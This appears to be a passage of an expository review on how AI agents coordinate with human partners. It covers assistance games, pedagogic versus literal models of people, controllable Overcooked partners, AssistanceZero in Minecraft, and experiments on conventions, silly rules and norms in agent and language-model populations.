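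A user with confirmation bias discounts bad results more heavily the more they already believe in an option. If a tester makes that option fail many times in a row, an accurate user eventually abandons it, while a user who is confident and biased enough tends to stick with it. Biechy and colleagues proved that a finite run of failures can distinguish the two users. The test can't detect a user who simply misses half of all successes, because it produces no successes to miss. It is also unpleasant for the partner, and a helper would usually do better to ask.

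### Letting people set their partner's behaviour

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let people tell an Overcooked agent what they wanted. During training, the agent received random weights for putting onions in the pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering it. It could see the weights, and each time it did one of these jobs, its reward rose or fell by that job's weight. The team's usual reward of 1 for each delivery stayed the same.

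In the main experiment, 116 people played with partners that had two settings, one for onions and one for dishes and deliveries. Each could be set to "Encourage", "Neutral" or "Discourage" (weights of 1, 0 and −1). In each of two kitchens, participants played three rounds with a partner whose settings they controlled, three with a partner whose settings they could see but not change, and three with a partner whose settings were hidden. They then chose a partner for a tenth round.

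In every kitchen, participants were most likely to choose the controllable partner. They also rated it as more effective and more enjoyable than the partner with fixed, visible settings, by 0.94 and 0.83 steps on a 21-step scale, after the researchers adjusted for the score. Ratings fell when a partner didn't seem to follow its settings, and the effectiveness and enjoyment ratings fell further when participants had chosen the settings themselves.

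Unlike the agents in the volunteer study, this one has a reason to give up points for its partner. Suppose the partner discourages dishes and deliveries. If the agent serves a soup anyway, it gains 1 for the delivery and loses 1 for each of the two jobs, which totals −1. It earns 0 if it leaves the soup in the pot, so it should do that even if nobody else will serve the soup. For this short list of wishes, the design meets the main requirement of the changed-goal check, because the partner's setting changes the agent's reward and can outweigh the score.

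The agent doesn't infer what a person wants, so people can express only the preferences that the controls cover, which don't include wanting a particular soup or a quiet corner of the kitchen. The settings people choose may also not reflect what they want for its own sake. In three kitchens, participants tended to encourage the agent to do one job and discourage it from doing the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictable partners, for which people were willing to give up bonus money, since they earned a bonus for every delivery. But some participants may have used the controls to set up a simple convention, such as "you do the onions and I'll serve," without knowing after only a few rounds that it would lower their score.

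### Inferring a partner's recipe

Researchers have also made agents work out what a partner is cooking without controls or words, as in the hidden-recipe kitchens of OvercookedV2. Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs, and one by Claude Opus 5 handles such a kitchen with a short rule. The cook who knows the recipe puts the first ingredient in the pot, and the other cook looks at it and fetches more of the same. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the same task to test communication through behaviour. It applies Other-Play by randomly swapping the two ingredients in what each agent sees during training.

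An agent that only matched what was already in the pot would also make correct placements in Distant Tomato, without representing its partner's tastes. It would add a third tomato to Mia's soup every time. The tally of 1.41 correct placements therefore doesn't show that the agent had learned anyone preferred tomatoes.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a kitchen where the rule is not enough. It is a version of Counter Circuit with three recipes: two onions and a tomato, one onion and two tomatoes, or one of each. A pot with one onion and one tomato fits all three, so the agent has to notice which bin its partner visits as well as what is in the pot. The agent can see only the squares within two steps of itself, so its partner is often out of sight.

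The researchers trained their agent to predict where an unseen partner was and what it would do next. They tested it with 12 partners whose hidden rewards weighted events such as picking up a tomato, as in the work of Yu and colleagues. The agent averaged 402.3 points, compared with 349.6 and 325.9 for two other methods.

This lead could come from better guesses about the recipe or about the partner's position. Position matters because the corridor is only one square wide and two cooks can't pass each other. Yang and colleagues report only the score for this kitchen, and their study with 66 people used a different game. The agent again learned from the task reward, so training rewarded it for identifying its partner's recipe only when that helped to earn points.

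As with CooT, a better measure would also include the partners' hidden rewards, which the researchers could calculate because they chose the weights. The informative games would be those in which a partner's favourite recipe was worth fewer points than the others.

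## Assistance games: the goal is known only to the human

An agent trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play adds the tomato to Mia's soup because training rewards it for the official score, whatever she wants. Designers can remove that conflict by making the partner's wishes the machine's only reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game for a human and a machine, which later papers usually call an assistance game. It works as follows:

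1. Chance draws a starting situation and a goal, θ, from a distribution that both players know.
2. The human sees θ, but the machine doesn't.
3. At each step, both players see the situation *s*. The human makes a move *a*ₕ and the machine makes a move *a*ₘ, and each sees what the other did.
4. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ₘ; θ), and the situation changes. The goal stays the same until the game ends.

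An assistance game is a common-payoff game, like Hanabi, but only the human knows what earns points. The machine learns what the human wants without adopting those desires as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person. Designers don't need to add a bonus for teaching or learning, because both players gain when the machine understands the goal.

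### Two blocks and two possible shapes

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use an assistance game small enough to work out by hand. A person and a machine are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks already stand in a stack. The person places the third, and then the machine places the last. The wide shape needs both of these blocks at the side of the stack, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, which gives these totals:

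| Person's block, then machine's | Person wants the wide shape | Person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| **Side, side** | 2 | 0 |
| **Side, top** | 0 | 2 |
| **Top, side** | 0 | 2 |
| **Top, top** | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the machine starts out giving the wide shape a probability of ¼. Nora wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. To learn from this, the machine needs to know how likely people with each goal are to make that move. It assumes that they build as they would if they were alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would then always choose the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could place either block first, and would choose the side half the time. By Bayes' rule,

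P(wide | side) = (¼ × 1) / (¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½) = 0.4.

The machine's expected score is now 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points for another side block and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points for a block on top. Its best response is to place the block on top, which completes the tall shape and leaves Nora with 0. Starting on top wouldn't have helped her, because the machine would then have assigned probability 1 to her wanting the tall shape.

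In general, a side block raises the probability of the wide shape from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is below ⅓, this new probability is below ½, and nobody who wants the wide shape can get it. The machine has the same payoff as Nora and calculates correctly, but it fails her because of what it assumes about how people act.

### Actions as lessons

Nora would get her shape if everyone who wanted the tall one started with the top block. A side block would then mean "wide", the machine's belief would rise from ¼ to 1, and every pair would score 2. Those who want the tall shape would lose nothing by helping her, since they need both blocks anyway.

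A person can also benefit from giving up some immediate reward to teach the machine. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the machine initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the machine would take two staples as evidence that the person prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. After seeing one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 points at first and gains about 4 later.

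The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the machine would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The example proves that acting like an expert working alone is not always the best way to teach the machine, even if the machine expects the person to act that way.

A machine can do better still if it expects lessons. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out how the two sides fit together. Their simulated person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the score the team can expect after that action, including the effect of the action on the machine's belief. A higher β means fewer mistakes. The machine uses the same formula to update its belief:

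new belief in θ ∝ (probability that a person with goal θ would act this way) × (old belief in θ).

The person's best action depends on how the machine will interpret it, and the machine's interpretation depends on how people choose their actions, so the researchers solved for both together.

They tested the solution in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. In one scenario, the person wants soup but the machine starts out expecting salad. Someone who wanted salad would add spinach, so the person waits instead. A machine that expects lessons infers that the person wants soup. One that assumes the person is acting as if it already knew the goal does not, and the meal fails. With four possible recipes, the pairs made the right meal this often:

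| How reliably the simulated person chooses | Person teaches and machine expects it | Person acts as if no teaching were needed, and machine expects that |
|---|---|---|
| **β = 1** | 29% | 24% |
| **β = 2.5** | 70% | 38% |
| **β = 5** | 97% | 46% |
| **No mistakes** | 100% | 71% |

These calculations show how much a pair can gain when each side's expectations about the other are correct. They don't show that people would behave like the simulated person.

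### A blue button for the red object

The pairs in the kitchen succeed because both players use the same code, and other codes may work equally well. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching each button to the object of its own colour seems natural, but the reverse code is just as stable, as in Lewis's signalling game. So even in a game designed for learning goals, the machine can't learn which object the person wants without a convention about the buttons.

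A pair can also settle on a bad code. In the block game, suppose people who want the wide shape start on top, people who want the tall shape start at the side, and the machine interprets their first moves accordingly. After a top block, it places its block at the side, because a second block on top would be worse. After a side block, it builds on top. Either way, they complete the tall shape. Nora still scores 0, and neither she nor the machine can do better by changing strategy alone.

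Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 2016. The best pair of policies in their theory assumes that the two players coordinated perfectly before the human learned the goal. The researchers called it "clearly infeasible" to program both players in practice. They left the coordination problem of how two independent players come to fit each other's policies to future work.

Lazarski and Fisac propose a way to settle the code in some games. They start with what a person would do alone and add one player at a time:

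1. A solitary person builds without thinking about the machine.
2. A literal machine interprets every move as a solitary person's.
3. A teaching person chooses moves by predicting how the literal machine will respond.
4. The final machine interprets every move as a teaching person's.

In the block game, this procedure works only if the literal machine sometimes makes mistakes. If it always chose its best response, it would complete the tall shape whatever the person did, so the person would have no reason to prefer one move to the other. Lazarski and Fisac assume that it errs more often when its two options look almost equally good. With the prior of ¼ and their standard noise setting, it places a block at the side 40 per cent of the time after a side block, and on top 12 per cent of the time after a top block. Someone who wants the tall shape then expects 1.76 points from starting on top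 and 1.20 from starting at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape expects −0.24 from starting on top and 0.80 from starting at the side. The two kinds of people prefer different moves, so the final machine can tell them apart.

Lazarski and Fisac proved that one pass through these steps is enough if every goal ends up with its own best moves and using those moves doesn't lower the score. The person and the final machine then score as well as they would if the machine had known the goal from the start. The computation is quick because its running time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human moves and machine moves.

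Off-belief learning builds conventions in Hanabi in a similar way, starting from a player that moves at random. In both methods, agreement depends on everyone starting from the same place. The solitary person's actions must also give the machine some information. Someone alone has no use for the coloured buttons, so a literal machine learns nothing from them and a teaching person has no reason to choose one over the other. Only something outside the calculation, such as the match between the colours, can settle what each button means.

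### Literal people and teaching people

The final machine in the block game treats a side block as proof that a person wants the wide shape. It is wrong if the person wanted the tall shape and happened to place the side block first. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to treat ordinary behaviour as a lesson or to treat a lesson as ordinary behaviour.

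In their example, a machine has to learn whether it may walk on some grass, given that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a teaching person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the machine starts at 50–50 and observes someone taking the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to ⅓ if the machine models people as literal, and to 0 if it models them as teachers. A machine that models people as teachers can therefore become wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden, because a literal person happened to take the pavement.

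Milli and Dragan proved a general ranking. Write *U*(person, machine) for the shared score. In any common-payoff game,

*U*(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ *U*(teaching, literal) ≥ *U*(literal, literal) ≥ *U*(literal, expects teaching).

The proof has three steps. First, a machine that expects teaching is by definition the best response to a person who teaches, so replacing it with a literal machine can't raise the score. Second, a person who teaches chooses their behaviour to do at least as well with a literal machine as a literal person does. Third, a literal machine is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a machine that expects teaching can't raise the score either. A person who teaches and a literal machine therefore never score worse than a literal person and a machine that expects teaching.

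The ranking holds in the block game. If a quarter of people want the wide shape, the average scores are:

| | Machine expects teaching | Machine is literal |
|---|---|---|
| **Person teaches** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Person is literal** | 1.25 | 1.5 |

#### What happened with real demonstrations

To test the theorem, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people recruited online moved through grids of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points a step, which made eight possible sets of rules. Some participants were paid only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and then move through a different grid, and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop back over safe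 tiles. Milli and Dragan then gave the recorded routes to literal machines and to machines that expected teaching, and had both infer the rules.

As the theorem predicts, machines that expected lessons did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than literal machines did with people who were. But with people who were trying to teach, literal machines did slightly, though not significantly, better than machines that expected lessons. The theorem doesn't predict this, because it assumes that the machine has an accurate model of how people teach.

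Part of the reason may be that people teach in different ways, or forget to. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers. When the researchers simulated a group with that mixture, the accuracy of the machine that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the literal machine's accuracy hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the result with real people, who must have departed from the model in other ways too.

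A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately won't necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan constructed a case in which the better predictor of actions is worse at identifying goals. A model can be badly wrong about how often people take an action and still identify the goal, provided that only people with that goal take it. Accuracy matters more for actions that people with different goals have in common.

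Lazarski and Fisac reply that average accuracy is not all that matters. In the block game, half of the literal people who want the tall shape don't get it from a machine that expects lessons, but any of them could have got it by starting on top. People who want the wide shape have no such option with the literal machine. Lazarski and Fisac therefore call the machine that expects lessons corrigible, by which they mean that a person can always steer it to the right goal, whatever it believed at first.

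That is an advantage for people who know how the machine will interpret them. First-time users don't know this, so Milli and Dragan's results are a better guide to what will happen with them. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only by calculation, so we don't know how quickly people would learn to use it.

### Sixteen houses in Minecraft

Early assistance games usually had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in the video game Minecraft, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. The team gains 1 point for each block it places or breaks correctly and loses 1 for each mistake.

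A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to avoid placing blocks. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the game is no longer an assistance game and the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

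The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these estimates to look ahead and compare possible moves. During training, a program that imitated people played the part of the human.

With this simulated human, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house, and the number of blocks the human had to place or break fell from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy an expert human helper built about 3 per cent and saved the human only about 4 actions.

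The researchers then recruited 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the copying assistant and with an expert human helper. They did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the copying assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

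This experiment includes a changed-goal check. Every participant had a different house, and none of the houses had appeared in training. A block that was right for one person would often have been wrong for another, so the assistant couldn't score well by building the same house for everyone. Mia would also do better with an assistance-game agent. If her mixed soup were one of the possible goals, an agent that recognised it would have good reason to add the onion.

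Still, the researchers chose the houses and the participants copied them. The study shows that the assistant can follow a goal that someone reveals by building, but not that it can find out what kind of house a person would like. The rules also fix the goal for the whole game. If a participant decided halfway through to leave out the roof, an assistant that had become certain of the original plan could not adjust, because under Bayes' rule a goal whose probability has fallen to 0 stays at 0.

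### The same goal, shown in another way

Changing the partner's goal is easy in an assistance game, because the game varies it anyway. The hard test is the changed-convention check.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method for solving assistance games thousands of times faster in some cases. In the solution to one game, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the machine begins by preparing meat. The person then prepares tomatoes for soup, but does nothing for a sandwich. Waiting would waste time for someone working alone, but here it means "sandwich", because a person who wanted soup would have prepared the tomatoes. Such codes can be delicate. A newcomer who wants soup but pauses to read the recipe will signal that they want a sandwich.

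In a larger version of the game, with four recipes, simulated people who taught as the theory predicts got the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time. Simulated people who acted as if they were alone got it about 70 per cent of the time if they made no mistakes, and about 40 per cent if they did. All of them wanted the same meals and had the same reward, so the difference came from how they showed what they wanted. In a small pilot study that they describe as very preliminary, Malik and colleagues also found some encouraging signs that real people do teach.

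Laidlaw and colleagues ran a broader check in Minecraft with eight simulated humans. Two had learned to build as efficiently as possible, three imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with planning. The researchers trained an assistant with each one and tested it with all the others. Most pairings still saved the simulated human some work. Assistants trained with the efficient builders did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best. Every simulated human had the goal of finishing its house, so how well an assistant served that goal depended partly on whose habits it had learned to interpret. The recordings came from only five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The later study with 16 participants is therefore better evidence that the assistant can cope with unfamiliar habits, though the assistant still fell well short of the human expert.

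Perhaps the assistant and the person could work out a code as they play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the person acts on a preference that may be new, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. The researchers designed a separate learning program for each player. The person's program keeps to one code for long stretches, and the assistant's program keeps a separate record of what has worked after each human action.

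They proved that the players' average score eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, turn out to be the same. But the players lose points while they learn, and the upper limit on that loss grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of rounds. Playing 16 times as many rounds multiplies the limit by about 8.

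If the players have agreed on certain signals beforehand, the limit grows only as the square root of *T*, so the same increase multiplies it by about 4. The person uses a prearranged sequence of actions to announce a change of code, and then spells out the new one. So even here, the best known result depends on a convention for announcing new codes. Whether players can learn as fast without one is an open question.

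This research is the most direct answer so far to the problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open. It applies when the assistant sees the true reward after every round, as the urn players do in the signalling game, but a helper in a real kitchen may never find out how much someone enjoyed the meal. The theorem also assumes the human follows a learning program that few people would recognise as their own behaviour.

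### Goals that are not on the list

In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain about the goal, but someone has already listed the goals it considers possible. Suppose Nora wants a tower, with both remaining blocks on top of the stack. If the list contains only the wide and tall shapes, her first block convinces the machine that she wants the tall one, and it puts its own block at the side. Because the tower starts with a probability of 0, no evidence can raise it, so the machine stays certain of the wrong goal and can't learn anything more from her.

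A machine might detect that none of the goals it is considering explains a person's actions. Lazarski and Fisac leave strange moves, such as placing a block far away from the others, out of their analysis. They say that a machine would typically lose confidence after such a move and not act. That would be a sensible safeguard, but it wouldn't help Nora, because her first move looks normal.

Designers can also make the list of possible goals longer. The Minecraft assistant can handle an enormous number of goals because it estimates each block separately instead of considering the goals one at a time. But every goal on its list is an arrangement of blocks, so the list can't include a person's wish to build the roof without help. The assistant earns the same reward whoever places the tiles. The general definition of an assistance game allows for such wishes, since the reward can depend on who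 does what, but this game leaves them out.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language models and represents each possible intention as a sentence. The list of possible goals could then include almost anything a person can describe, such as wanting to build a roof alone. The reward is the value of the final result to the user minus a penalty for the actions that the user and the assistant took. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest something similar for training chatbots, with a second language model judging whether the assistant has completed a task that only the simulated user knew at the start.

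This is a good answer to the complaint that the list is too short, but it leaves two other decisions with the designer. Somebody still has to decide what counts as satisfying a sentence, and *Rational Clarification* also fixes a model of how users with each intention behave. Behaviour alone can't determine what someone wants, so telling one intention from another depends heavily on that model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", but a machine can converge only on a purpose its design allows for, and only if it interprets people's actions correctly.

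## Arbitrary rules and social norms: when following a convention is part of acting well

People want others to keep their conventions, which is one of Lewis's conditions for calling something a convention. An agent that follows local conventions is therefore already doing part of what people want. Some Hanabi players even preferred a partner that earned them fewer points, perhaps because its hints were familiar. The changed-convention and changed-goal checks, however, treat a partner's conventions and wishes as separate. The overlap between the two is probably the best objection to a firm line between conventions and values, though its strength depends on the rule.

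### Driving on the right, queuing and serving men first

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates conventions from social norms by the problems they solve. With a convention, people mainly want to do as others do, so following it doesn't clash with self-interest. A social norm applies when people can gain by cooperating but their interests also conflict, so each may be tempted to break it. People follow the norm if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that those others think everyone should. They often enforce it through gossip, open criticism and exclusion, though Bicchieri notes that some norms go unenforced.

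Conventions and social norms both depend on what other people do. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), Bicchieri contrasts them with moral norms, which people consider binding whatever others do. You can reasonably excuse not paying your dues by pointing out that nobody else pays, but a soldier can't excuse killing prisoners by saying that other soldiers did it. A value, as used here, is something a person cares about whether or not others do. It can be a moral commitment or just a preference, like Mia's wish for mixed soup, and it can be a reason not to follow a convention or social norm.

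Three examples show the differences. The third is an imaginary village where shopkeepers serve every man before any woman.

| | Could someone gain by breaking the rule alone? | If everyone else stopped following it | A value that can count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving on the right** | No, they would risk a crash | They would stop too | Safety, if a child runs into the lane |
| **Queuing** | Yes, by getting served sooner | Most people would stop too | Need, if someone at the back is ill |
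| **Serving men first** | Yes, a woman could get served sooner | Most people would probably stop too | Equal treatment |

The village custom works much like the queue. People expect one another to follow it and complain when somebody doesn't. Even a shopkeeper who thinks it unfair may follow it, since Bicchieri reports that people tend to do what they think their group approves of, even when they personally oppose it. A robot that learned only by watching could follow both rules perfectly without recognizing the important difference between them, which is that the queue treats everyone alike while the custom keeps order in a way that disadvantages women.

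Philosophers disagree about where conventions end and norms begin. In *Normativity, Conventions, and Norms*, Valković (2018) defends Lewis's account, against Bicchieri's, of how conventions bind people. People get angry at drivers on the wrong side of the road and at queue-jumpers, but most drivers would keep to the right even if nobody complained, whereas a queue may not last without complaints.

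The objection is therefore strongest for driving, because everyone wants a self-driving car to keep to the right, at least while other drivers do. A robot that waits its turn in the queue does what the other customers want, but not what its owner wants if the owner is in a hurry. In the village shop, a robot that follows the custom pleases the people who support it but wrongs the women it keeps waiting.

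### Smoked feathers

A rule can matter a lot to people even if it has no obvious use. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and "important" if it does. An arbitrary rule can still be important in this sense. For example, a country could choose either side of the road for driving, but keeping to the chosen side prevents crashes.

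Their main example comes from studies of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow, which seems to serve no practical purpose. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. A machine that copied only the steps that make an arrow fly would produce good arrows but break rules that the Awá care about.

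To find out why groups might keep such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents:

1. The program pairs members at random and picks a rule. One member is the possible victim and the other is a bystander.
2. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is someone who punishes violations, and breaks it otherwise.
3. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider doesn't. If it is silly, the victim's score stays the same.
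4. Punishers pay a small cost in every interaction to show that they are punishers.
5. Members revise their estimates of how many others punish. Anyone can leave for good and earn nothing more.

If a share θ of members punish, a victim under an important rule can expect θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 points. Ignoring any points lost to signalling, membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members punish. Silly rules add interactions without replacing important ones, so they give members more chances to find out who punishes.

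The researchers ran 1,000 groups in each setting. When members were already confident that 60 per cent of the group punished, silly rules were only a burden. As the burden of signalling grew, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often than groups with few.

The researchers then made members less confident in their starting estimate that 60 per cent of the group were punishers, giving it the weight of two observations instead of 50. Seeing one bystander who didn't punish would now lower the estimate to 40 per cent instead of 59. When signalling was only a small burden and nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share of punishers was only 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules broke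 up sooner. That was better for their members, who would have been worse off staying.

Silly rules may therefore help people in ways they don't notice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether people would become less confident that others will enforce important rules if large numbers of machines ignored the silly ones, but they don't answer the question. They also warn against treating all rules alike. A machine that cannot follow every rule should give up the silly ones first. To do that, it has to know which rules people enforce and what each rule does for them.

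### A harmless berry

In that model, members already knew how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, made agents learn this by trial and error. From each population of 12 agents, eight at a time gathered berries in a simulated world. A berry was worth 4 points, but a pink one poisoned the agent 100 steps later, after which each berry it ate was worth only 1. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three conditions:

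- *No rules.* Agents could eat anything, and punishing never paid.
- *Important rule.* An agent that ate a pink berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who then punished it gained 15 points instead of losing 20.
- *Silly rule.* The taboo on pink berries remained, and one harmless kind of berry was also taboo.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effects came too late for them to identify the cause. With either set of rules, they did learn to avoid it, because punishment usually came sooner than the poison's effects.

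Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of rules and divided the training into ten periods. In the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, populations with the extra taboo earned significantly more than those with only the important rule (*p* = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The extra taboo helped even though each justified punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, because the target lost 35 and the punisher gained only 15.

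The harmless taboo seems to have helped by giving agents more practice at punishing, which requires the same skill whatever the rule. Obeying is different because agents must learn to recognise each forbidden berry. The researchers also tested agents one at a time in a room with a single object. Agents trained with the harmless taboo punished marked players more readily and avoided the poisonous berry more reliably.

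The first version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that the benefit tended to be larger when more agents shared the world or when the cause of the poisoning was harder to identify, though the pattern was uneven. It also reports that the group earned more only in the middle of training, and that the experimenters supplied the rules. The experiment therefore can't explain how a group comes to have a harmless taboo.

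These agents benefited from following rules, but they obeyed both taboos for the same reason. If the poison moved from pink berries to blue ones while the taboos stayed the same, the agents would presumably keep avoiding pink berries and eat the blue ones, since populations without a rule against the poison never learned to avoid it. Their skill at following rules would not help them notice that the rule no longer protected them.

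Researchers have also begun to test language models with silly rules. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 made-up norms, such as writing more than 400 words, which models have to infer from a community's interactions. Models cannot rely on norms they remember from training, so this is a useful test of whether they can learn a new convention. But the norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a high score would not show that a model can tell a harmless rule from a harmful one.

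### A name that no member preferred

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli let groups of language models develop their own conventions. Each group had 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly paired two copies at random and asked each to choose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five interactions, but the prompt didn't mention a wider group.

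The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much weaker than today's best models. Every group settled on one name, and all but the Llama-2 groups did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed on one name.

Any letter would have worked equally well, and the program shuffled the list every time, yet groups settled on some letters much more often than others. Individual copies sometimes favoured those letters from the start, but the bias also appeared when they hadn't. Given a choice between Q and M, copies of Llama-3.1 with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. They chose it 48.7 per cent of the time in the second interaction and 56.3 per cent in the third. After that, successful matches reinforced M until the group usually agreed on it.

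The bias came from how copies reacted to experience. A copy that had matched its partner nearly always repeated its choice, and one that had failed nearly always switched. But after two failures, the letters were no longer equally likely. Copies that had tried M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

A group can therefore favour a convention that none of its members preferred at the start. M earned the copies no more than Q, so their tendency to choose M after certain experiences gave them no reason to want it as the group's name, even if the tendency could be called a preference. Testing each copy's first choice would not have revealed this tendency.

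Once a group had agreed on one of two names, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other. If there were enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched. The share needed depended on the model and on which name the group was using, and ranged from 2 per cent of the group for Llama-3 (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent for Llama-2. Llama-3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

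After the switch, the agents match as well as they did before, so their scores don't show that a stubborn minority chose the name for everyone. That is harmless when the name is a letter, but with a custom like serving men first, it matters who imposed the rule and who is worse off under it. Ashery and colleagues suggest that future experiments use norms about gender and race. Their results also limit the objection that conventions are part of what people want, because members of a group may strongly want to match one another without caring which convention lets them do it.

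### Norms instead of preferences

Some researchers think norms are a better target for alignment than preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that preferences change, that people sometimes cannot rank their options, and that oppressive surroundings can shape what people want. They propose aligning each AI system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. An assistant should help its user as a good assistant would, which might include refusing to harm someone else.

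This is a serious challenge to defining alignment by what one partner wants. If Mia tells a robot to push to the front of a queue for her, a robot that cares only about her wishes has no reason to refuse. Norms also have practical advantages. People who disagree about what matters in life can still agree on rules, and a limited set of rules may be easier for a machine to learn than everybody's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that much training already works this way. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether they are helpful or harmless, not which ones they would enjoy.

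An agent that only follows norms cannot tell when they should change. Santos-Lang and Homan argue that an agent can master coordination without this ability. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work, and a good coordinator can fit in with either. The same agent could fit in with a sexist norm without recognising that people should abandon it.

Santos-Lang and Homan argue that their game with more players than chairs does require this ability. With five players and four chairs, a fixed ranking lets the same three players win every round, while taking turns lets each player win 60 per cent of the time. In preliminary tests, the researchers asked five language models to recommend moves and judged that all five failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the fixed ranking.

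They also prove that if these are the only two strategies, and players switch whenever it helps them in the long run, everyone ends up taking turns or doing equally well. But the proof assumes that when the lowest-ranked player switches, the others who have not yet switched will follow. In a real group, someone who switches alone can't count on that, especially if the people at the top benefit from the ranking. The theorem gives players a reason to prefer taking turns, but doesn't show how a group that follows a ranking could change.

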